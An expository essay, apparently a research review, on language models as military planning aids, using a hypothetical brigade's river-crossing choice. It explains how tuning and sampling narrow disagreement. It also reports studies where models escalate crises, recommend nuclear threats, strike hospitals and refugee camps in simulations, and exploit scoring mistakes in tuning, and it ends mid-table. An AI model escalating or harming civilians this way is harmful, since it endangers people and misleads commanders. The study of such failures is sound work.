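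Opponents also adapt. Probasco and colleagues liken predicting where the enemy will move to guessing an opponent's next choice in rock, paper, scissors. Many flips of a fair coin will establish that the chance of heads is 50%, but they won't help predict the next flip. Enemy commanders are even harder to predict because they can try to surprise the brigade. If they learn that the brigade expects their reserve to stay put, they have a reason to move it.

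Even a good record can mislead when conditions change. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues also warn that software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape is different. In a war, a new enemy commander or a new kind of drone may change how an army fights, so a model that forecast well last year may not do so now.

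Forecasting is still possible, and AI models have become good at it. ForecastBench, a continuing test, takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases, including ACLED's conflict records, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still ahead of every model. By July 2026 the models had likely caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is partly extrapolated, because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the models have answered different ones since. Professionals still lead the bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to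 the review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

An enemy with plans of its own may be a harder test. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models reports from Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. They paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times to closely estimate the true probability of every later event. On questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate. For events with an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. When the researchers revealed a new fact, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

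The test put the models at a disadvantage, because the base rate drew on other games that the models hadn't seen, and the researchers asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could. In a city-building game, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate on the same kind of question. A good forecasting record in one setting is therefore little evidence of how well a model will forecast in another, and a staff needs the model's record on questions like its own.

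### Puzzles, mysteries and failed plans

If the brigade crosses the river upstream and the attack fails, nobody will be able to show whether another plan would have been better. Lee and colleagues could replay a game 1,000 times, but a real battle happens only once, and the result of a simulated replay would depend on how the enemy was simulated.

Pfaff, a retired colonel with a doctorate in philosophy, starts from this problem in both the monograph and a shorter commentary, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026). Both use the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer, and more data and computing power often bring it closer. More data doesn't help in the same way with a mystery, such as what an enemy intends. Pfaff is not quite consistent about why, since in the commentary a mystery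 has no objectively correct solution, while in the monograph it may have one that people can't recognise when they find it. The monograph's looser definition fits enemy intentions better, because the enemy commander may already have decided what to do with the reserve, while the commentary's stricter one fits the choice between the bridge and the battalion.

Armed forces usually base their trust in software on its reliability. Engineers validate the software and test it in varied conditions, users record its successes and failures, and experts review the results. Pfaff accepts this approach for image classifiers, since people can check the labels and engineers can retrain a model that gets them wrong. Plans are harder to check by their results, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

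Pfaff's example is General Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Against accepted principles, Grant left his supply lines behind, manoeuvred between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with an unprotected line of retreat. He took Vicksburg, but Pfaff concedes that the move may have been a gamble under political pressure rather than a brilliant insight, and we can't tell from the victory which it was. Similarly, if one plan has a 60% chance of success and its rival 40%, and the chances are independent, then 16% of the time the better plan would fail where the worse one would have succeeded.

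The argument is convincing for plans but less so for predictions, which Pfaff puts in the same group because nobody can know in advance whether they are true. Nobody can know in advance whether it will rain tomorrow either, but weather forecasters have long records that anyone can score. A question such as "Will the reserve move within three days?" also has an outcome that can be checked against the prediction. If a system answers a few hundred such questions, its predictions can be given a Brier score, although the difficulties with comparable cases still apply. A plan can't be scored this way because the staff never sees what the rejected alternative would have done.

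### Can anyone measure fit?

Pfaff would ask whether the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment, not only whether the model is reliable. The idea comes from biology. A mosquito has very limited cognition but can sense what it needs to survive. Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is how accurately and intelligibly the system shows what matters. Inferential fit is how plausible and coherent the resulting explanations are, and how well they guide action. Output and adaptive fit is whether decisions turn out well and improve with feedback. The staff would score each part in every decision cycle, and a decline would be a warning that their understanding of the battlefield was getting worse.

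Some of this is measurable. A staff can count how many real anomalies the software detected, how many it missed and how many false ones it reported, and engineers can check how often new data differ from the training data. But many of the other scores are opinions. Pfaff would measure plausibility by having people rate how well each hypothesis explains the evidence, and a staff that has misread the enemy will probably rate its own misreading highly. Pfaff would also measure "cognitive resonance", Putnoki and Orosz's term for how well a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. On this measure, a system that always told commanders what they already thought would score very highly.

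Pfaff acknowledges that the quality of a decision can be fully assessed only after execution. This again raises the problem that a failed plan may have been the best one. Pfaff answers that fit only has to be good enough, meaning better than the competition's, just as predators don't need to catch all their prey. But a predator's success is a hit rate over many hunts, which is a kind of reliability record.

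Fit is still a useful idea, because a headquarters can use a reliable model badly. Adaptation looks like the easiest part of it to test. In an exercise, the organisers could secretly change the enemy's main effort halfway through and time how long staffs with and without the software take to notice. The organisers would know the right answer, so the staffs would not have to rate their own understanding.

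### Who decides what comes first

Even with perfect forecasts, the brigade would still have to choose whether to take the bridge or reach the battalion first. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that no analysis can settle this choice. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner who has used language models in campaign planning at US Forces Japan. Priority, Denzel argues, is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority", whereas planners who try to optimise assume that it is already in the data and that better analysis will reveal it.

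The practical danger is a plan that avoids the choice. Denzel finds that language models readily produce balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives and a task for everyone. For the brigade, such a plan would send half the force to the bridge and half towards the battalion. These plans look complete, although nobody has decided what to give up when time or resources run short. Better data, better prompts or a new weighting scheme won't settle that. A commander who names a main effort takes visible responsibility for whatever suffers as a result.

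The commander has the authority to choose but can still choose badly. Suppose the commander puts the bridge first because they believe the battalion can hold out for four days. That belief is a forecast about ammunition, water and enemy attacks, and the staff can examine it. Many disagreements about priority probably include factual ones like this. After the staff has dealt with those, the commander still has to decide how much the battalion's survival matters compared with an early crossing.

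Analysis can also narrow the choice by removing bad plans. In this invented comparison, lower numbers are better throughout:

| Plan | Hours until the brigade holds the bridge | Hours until it reaches the battalion | Expected casualties | Helicopters needed (12 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge first | 12 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Battalion first | 40 | 18 | 60 | 0 |
| Split the force | 44 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
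| Air assault on both | 8 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The air assault is infeasible because the brigade has only 12 helicopters. Splitting the force is a dominated plan, meaning another plan is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. "Battalion first" reaches both objectives sooner and with fewer casualties, so a commander who cares about these outcomes has no reason to split the force, however much weight they give each one. Denzel accepts much of this and thinks AI is most valuable in planning when it quickly shows which ideas fail under competing demands and constraints.

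This kind of elimination depends on accurate estimates and a complete list of criteria. If splitting the force would confuse the enemy and keep its reserve from moving, a staff whose table has no column for surprise will reject that option too early. A staff that had judged Grant's plan only on secure supplies and a safe line of retreat would have rejected it.

"Bridge first" and "battalion first" both remain options. The first reaches the bridge 28 hours sooner, the second reaches the battalion 30 hours sooner, and the table doesn't show how to weigh those hours against each other. If an officer asks a language model which plan to choose, it will probably pick one anyway and give reasons.

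## How a language model turns many opinions into one answer

A language model's answer to a question like "bridge or battalion first?" comes from three stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to imitate a huge amount of human writing. In tuning, the developer pushes it towards answers that score well with raters. In sampling, which happens when an officer asks the question, the software draws one reply from the many the model could produce. Pretraining roughly preserves the disagreement among the people who wrote the text, but tuning and sampling usually hide much of it.

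In a hypothetical example, 100 experienced planners consider the brigade's problem. Forty-five would take the bridge first, 35 would relieve the battalion first, and 20 would wait a day for reinforcements.

### Fitting the authors

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every fragment that might come next in a text. The training software then applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment the author actually wrote. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, points out that the average penalty, called cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score for forecasts. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the planners' answers appear in the text in their true proportions of 45%, 35% and 20%, a model that matches those proportions has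 an average penalty of 1.05, while a model that gives the answers 80%, 15% and 5% has an average penalty of 1.36. Pretraining therefore discourages a model from being more certain than the people who wrote the text are as a group.

The result is roughly a weighted mixture of what many authors would have written:

probability of an answer = sum over all authors of (author's weight × probability that the author would give that answer)

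An author's weight depends on how much they wrote and how closely their writing resembles the question, not directly on how well they plan. If the 20 planners who would wait had each published five articles, and everyone else one, waiting would make up 56% of the mixture and "bridge first" only 25%. The wording of a prompt also changes the weights, so a question phrased like a logistics manual draws more on people who write logistics manuals. Secret plans have no weight in a model trained only on public text.

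### Tuning towards a reward

After pretraining, a model may continue a question with more questions, so developers tune it to give useful answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, called its reward. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this alone can lead to a narrow set of replies that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model, multiplied by a number written β.

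*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal trade-off. For every answer, take the reward and subtract β × log(new probability ÷ old probability). At the best balance, the result must be the same for all answers, because otherwise moving a little probability from one answer to another would still bring a gain. Solving for the new probability gives:

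new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each value by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

Suppose raters like the decisive tone of the "bridge first" answers, so those answers earn a reward exactly β higher than the others. The 45 for that plan is multiplied by exp(1), about 2.72, and becomes 122, while the 35 and the 20 stay the same. The new total is 177, so the shares are 69%, 20% and 11%. The plan's share has risen from 45% to 69% even though no planner has changed their mind and nobody has learned anything new about the river.

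Raters who valued caution could give waiting the same advantage, even if they knew nothing about river crossings. Waiting would then rise from last place to first, with 40%. An advantage of only 0.81β would be enough to tie it with "bridge first".

If β is halved and the rewards stay the same, the share of "bridge first" in the original example rises from 69% to 86%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the training goal itself, since a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the best-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this pressure but does not remove it.

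### Drawing one reply

The software that runs the model has a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04, or about 55%, 34% and 11% after rescaling. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely answer.

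| What happens to the planners' split | Bridge first | Battalion first | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model reproduces it | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, no tuning | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Tuning favours "bridge first" (reward/β = 1) | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| The same tuning, then temperature 0.5 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| Tuning favours waiting (reward/β = 1) | 33% | 26% | 40% |
| The software always takes the likeliest answer, no tuning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

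Temperature can widen or narrow a lead that pretraining and tuning have produced, but, as Jo notes, it can't change the order of the answers.

Sharpening improves answers when people make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a model trained on chess games by players below a certain rating, which played better than any of them at low temperature. The paper explains this as a hidden majority vote. For example, if every player makes the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a model that copies the players also makes the best move 40% of the time. A model that always chooses the most likely move makes the best move every time.

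The effect works only if the players vary, and it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. It also works only if there is a best move. When the question is what to prioritize, the 20 planners who would wait may simply value the soldiers' lives more than the others do, and outvoting them would not correct an error.

### What the simple account leaves out

Temperature acts on each fragment of a reply in turn, not on whole plans, so the table is exact only if the answer is a single fragment such as A, B or C. Jo gives the example of "umbrella", which a model may produce as "um" and "brella", with a probability for each part. The same plan can also be worded in thousands of ways, which split its probability. Early fragments also constrain later ones, so a reply that opens with "Seize the bridge" will probably go on to justify seizing the bridge, however likely or unlikely that plan was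 before the reply began.

Real tuning also falls short of the ideal formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which every answer is either valid or invalid. When the model can't exactly represent the ideal blend of valid answers, a small β tends to push it towards just a few of them.

The mixture describes a model's output better than its inner workings. A model doesn't store a list of authors and their views. Training forces it to learn patterns that hold across many texts, and these patterns let it answer questions nobody has written about. This ability bears on whether models can do more than aggregate opinions.

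### Three ways to represent disagreement

Researchers who want models to reflect disagreement pursue three different goals, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define in a survey of 70 works:

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of views that people actually hold on a question. For the brigade, the model would set out the case for each of the three plans.
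- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies. Asked to put the battalion's survival above everything else, the model would follow that priority through.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in a particular population give it. Over 100 separate requests, the model would recommend the bridge about 45 times.

A model can achieve one of these kinds of pluralism and fail at another. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it does little to help an officer who asks once, gets "wait a day", and cannot know that this was the least popular of three answers. Overton pluralism would help that officer more, but researchers give it less attention. Wu and Bodhwani assign works to 38 places in their classification, and only four of those are under Overton pluralism.

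Each goal also needs a reference population. The 100 planners could be American colonels, allied staff officers or retired generals who write for journals, and the split would probably differ. Even a model that matches the whole population perfectly can be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two equal groups, one favouring option A by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that attributed each group's views to the other would still get the overall 50–50 split right, but if one group were logistics officers, a commander who asked for their view would get the opposite of what most of them thought.

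### Majority-default collapse

Opinion surveys can be used to measure how much disagreement is missing from a model's answers, because pollsters have recorded how people divided. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term majority-default collapse for a model that puts its probability on one answer although many people chose others. They tested four small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,088 survey questions from 131 countries that yields 28,763 question-country pairs. Of these pairs, 56.8% had no clear majority, meaning that the most popular answer had 60% support or less.

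The 60% threshold is a little high, since most people would call 58% a majority. But Wu and colleagues found the same pattern of collapse with other thresholds, and the planners' 45% would fall below most of them. In pairs without a clear majority, the models put too much weight on one answer. In one case they did so even though no answer had more than 30% support.

Three of the four models matched the surveys less closely when told to consider several viewpoints before answering. Wu and colleagues had more success by inventing many people of different ages, religions and education levels, asking the model for each one's view, and averaging the results.

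Some of the collapse may come from sampling, because the researchers measured the models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, even a model that perfectly matched the planners' 45/35/20 split would give the bridge a probability of about 92%. The test also used civilian survey questions and models far weaker than the best of 2026, so it doesn't show how much disagreement among officers a current planning assistant would hide.

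Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, review earlier studies and find that these most consistently name post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, as the main cause of narrower output. In their own study of proposed climate solutions, they compared models before and after tuning in eight open-weight families, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 replies to each. They add that narrowing isn't always harmful, because tuning is supposed to remove false and toxic replies. A model that never proposes an air assault with helicopters the brigade doesn't have, for example, is more useful even though its answers are less varied.

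*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an overly narrow range of answers as a form of miscalibration. The paper extends calibration beyond a model's stated confidence to the whole spread of its answers, and proposes comparing that spread with the one the model ought to have. By this standard, a model that gives the same reply every time to a question that divides people is overconfident, even if the reply is reasonable. The paper cites research in which models answered nuanced survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, as if each had a correct answer.

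Hu and colleagues say that models are often well calibrated after pretraining and become less so during tuning. They also describe a gap between what a model can state and how it behaves. For example, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure correctly, but its simulated flips don't match it. Asking a model the same question 20 times and counting the replies is therefore not equivalent to polling 20 planners.

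*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* bases its argument on other people's experiments and addresses some objections, including that users often want a single best answer. Hu and colleagues reply that a system's designers still need to know how uncertain the model is, so that they can decide when to show one answer and when to show several. This is persuasive, but the standard is harder to apply to plans than to coins. A coin's correct distribution is in the prompt, while for the brigade someone has to decide whose opinions count, and those opinions could be wrong even if the model matched them.

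Developers can undo some of the narrowing by training for it. Jo retrained a very small Llama model on the share of respondents who gave each answer in American opinion surveys. On questions the model hadn't seen, its average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, while the best single temperature setting reduced it only to 0.17. However, another version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

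### Can a model go beyond its authors?

A model whose answers were only a reweighted blend of existing opinion could never tell a commander anything that people hadn't already thought of. Wilcox and Metcalf make roughly this claim, based partly on an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025. Army strategists on a basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, using Scale AI's Donovan system. In another of the college's games that month, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. The students settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which was also absent from the scenario. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

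Wilcox and Metcalf explain the omission by distinguishing induction, which predicts from earlier observations, from abduction, by which they mean inference about a problem that has no precedent. They argue that command requires abduction, citing the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. Because models learn from existing text, Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that they can only perform induction and that no amount of prompting will produce an unforeseen insight.

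The exercise doesn't support such a strong conclusion, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. Taiwan is one of the most common subjects in writing on conflict between the United States and China, so even a model that could only recombine old text had plenty to work with. It seems more likely that the model left Taiwan out because a prompt about a cyber-attack gives most weight to people who write about cyber-attacks, and nothing in this one pointed to the wider region. The students also overlooked Taiwan, and they were presumably capable of abduction, so the omission doesn't show that the model wasn't. A better test would ask staffs and models separately what a proposal had left out, and compare their replies with a list drawn up beforehand.

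Training on tasks with checkable answers weakens their general argument. The reward comes from a checker, such as a program that runs the model's code or verifies its proof, so raters' tastes don't affect it. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct proof earns a reward of 10β while everything else earns nothing. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, ideal tuning would raise the success rate to about 69%, even if most authors believed the theorem was false.

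Under the formula, an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But a model builds its replies from small fragments, so it gives at least a tiny probability to a vast number of sentences that nobody has written. The practical difficulty is finding the rare good ones often enough to reward them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that training with right-or-wrong rewards makes models' confidence less reliable. Tuning can also improve the first attempt while reducing the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

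Tools also let a model use more than the opinions of the people who wrote its training text. When it runs a program to work out when the last truck will reach the river, the result depends on the convoy's length and speed, not on what people have written about convoys. A drone report from this morning can correct what all those writers believed last year. Tools help only if the model uses them, and Hu and colleagues report that overconfident models sometimes don't, even when they need precise arithmetic or current information.

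### A proof that most experts didn't expect

The mathematics of 2026 is the clearest evidence that models can do more than average opinions. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and that others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, and a model that reported the most popular expert opinion would have given that answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable to within an arbitrarily small margin. In November it released another, which proved that no method can do better.

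Mathematicians quickly confirmed the October result in their own ways. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit method that comes as close to 9/4 as desired. The November result has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, which the group Go Check Yourself updated on 5 December 2026, reports that an independent rebuild of that proof passed two separate checking programs. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis that November while working with Claude.

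The October proof recombines older ideas. According to Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, it joins constructions based on multiplying polynomials to a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. Polynomials are a good starting point because their products take few multiplications to compute. Two polynomials with three terms each have nine pairs of terms, but interpolation, which recovers the product from its values at a few points, needs only five multiplications. The proof turns batches of polynomial multiplications into matrix multiplications. But Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), who extended the result to other number systems in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, credit the proof with new ideas.

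Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found similarly mixed results in a wider sample of OpenAI's output, 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts that the company released in October. Xie repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings. Some devices appeared to have no precedent, but none amounted to a new foundational theory. Xie used AI to read the manuscripts and calls the judgments provisional.

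"Models only recombine" is largely true of these proofs, and of most human mathematics, if recombining means building with existing ideas. But if the phrase means that models' conclusions can't depart from the prevailing opinion, the exponent of 9/4 is a counterexample.

### Questions that have no checker

The proof assistant Lean can verify a correct proof no matter how few people expected it. Military planners have a comparable check for the convoy question, but they can check forecasts only after the event. If developers train a model on a simulation instead, it will learn plans that beat the simulated enemy.

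A program cannot check whether a bridge matters more than a battalion, so people, or models that stand in for them, have to rate the answers during training. Further training brings the model closer to what these raters prefer, but it does not show whether they are right. On such questions, it is mostly accurate to describe a model as an aggregator of opinions, though the raters' opinions may count for more than those in the text it was trained on.

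Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may still help with the factual parts of the question. A model that has become good at finding gaps in proofs might notice that a plan assumes six days of water when the battalion last reported four.

Original plans are also hard to use because there is no automatic way to check them. Suppose 2% of planners would have proposed something like Grant's march on Vicksburg without secure supply lines, and the other 98% a conventional plan. A model that reproduced this split would suggest the march once in 50 replies. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce that to about once in 2,400. Raising the temperature would bring back the unorthodox plans, along with many bad ones. Mathematicians can check proofs with software such as Lean, but a military staff would have to use judgment to tell the good plans from the bad.

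## The leanings models show on military questions

Tuning can push a language model towards one answer to a question that divides officers, but a single reply doesn't show which way the model leans or how strongly. To find out, researchers ask the question many times and in many wordings. They record which way the answers lean, how much they vary, and how far they shift when the wording changes or the model is assigned a role. These measurements show the model's opinionatedness, meaning how strongly and consistently it favours one answer where informed people disagree.

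### Leaning or inconsistency

In a hypothetical test, an officer asks three models whether the brigade should take the bridge or relieve the battalion first. The officer words the question four ways and asks each version 25 times. The table shows how many replies put the bridge first.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 96 |
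| B | 13 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 50 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Model A has a strong and stable leaning. Models B and C both choose the bridge half the time, but B's answers vary even when the wording stays the same, while C's depend entirely on the wording. An officer who asks B the question a few times will soon notice the inconsistency. C gives the same answer each time the officer uses the same wording, so the officer may mistake an effect of the phrasing for a firm judgment.

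In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI (2026) applied this method to nuclear policy. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up between 8% of answers, for ERNIE 4.5, and 23%, for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

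Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts. This figure makes them look less consistent than they are, because a model that picks its most common option 85% of the time would give five identical answers in only 44% of cases. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of prompts, and those prompts produced 78% of its nuclear answers, so much of its apparent preference for nuclear threats was inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with five identical answers on 72% of prompts. It recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model, though nuclear use made up only 1.9% of its answers.

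The firmest leaning in the benchmark concerned nuclear proliferation rather than escalation. When asked whether a state such as Japan, Ukraine or Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. Governments and scholars disagree about this, and nine states have nuclear weapons. An officer who asked five times would almost always get the same advice each time and could easily take the matter as settled.

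Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but staffs usually receive prose. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 replies at a time and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, while changing a text's meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference, and replies from all five models typically differed by more than that.

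One pair of GPT-4 replies scored 0.73 on a measure of how much the content of plans varies. The first plan called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops. The second called for spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats. Both began by taking the dispute to the United Nations, so two plans can differ a great deal in content and still lean the same way.

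When Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, most models' replies still varied about as much as they did with one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2. Officers in a headquarters who phrase the same question differently will therefore get varied advice whatever the temperature setting.

### What an assigned role changes

Jensen and colleagues also kept each crisis the same and changed the country that the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and suggested a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be justified, since their nuclear doctrines differ.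 In a small sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But when a staff asks a model to play the enemy in a war game, the country's name alone can triple how often the model recommends nuclear threats or use.

Jensen led an earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. In the newer benchmark, the United States had the lowest average rate of nuclear recommendations. These results can both be true because the benchmarks tested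 different models and different kinds of force, but they show that a staff can learn little about leanings on one question from leanings on a related one.

Personal traits had much less effect than nationality in an earlier comparison with human experts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a war game about a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less by this measure. Describing every simulated player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. The simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". If a military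 staff asks a model to argue first as a cautious logistics officer and then as a bold tank commander, both answers may reflect the model's own view.

Instructions could also backfire. The human teams had orders from the president to protect American lives first, then the ships, and to avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing, it fired on Chinese vessels more often.

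### Escalation in simulated crises

Much of the research on escalation follows the design of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations and chose from 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days, while another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

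They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, an untuned version of GPT-4. Every model escalated at first, even when no nation had attacked another, and none showed a significant overall decline in escalation. GPT-3.5 had the steepest rise, from an average escalation score of about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up around 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions and at most about 0.2% of any tuned model's. GPT-4-Base justified one strike with "We have it! Let's use it." Tuning seems to have removed most of the nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 2025 across 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5.

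Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, reran the peaceful version of this game to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variant ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
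| Prompt asks for a strategy that balances objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt asks for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The added prompts made up fewer than 50 of the roughly 1,800 words of instructions. A 50-word summary of research on escalation, without a request to reflect, lowered the score by only 8%. The nations still escalated under the best settings, but their scores on the last day were about 40% lower than before. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

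Elbaum and Panter's results show that users can shift a model's leaning with little effort, at least in one small model. They acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so the results don't show that the advice improved. A model told to think about de-escalation will recommend more of it, including in cases where a show of force would have deterred an attack. A prompt that stressed resolve might well have the opposite effect. Either way, the person who wrote the prompt has put an opinion into the answer, and a commander who sees only the recommendation won't know it.

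### Civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) adapted the same design to measure which targets models would strike and how many civilian casualties they would accept. In each simulation, six unnamed nations, again run by copies of one model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 ten times each in three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 simulations in total.

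The nations could choose up to three of 30 actions per turn. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which appear to violate the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military objects. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

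| Model | Simulations with a civilian target struck | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
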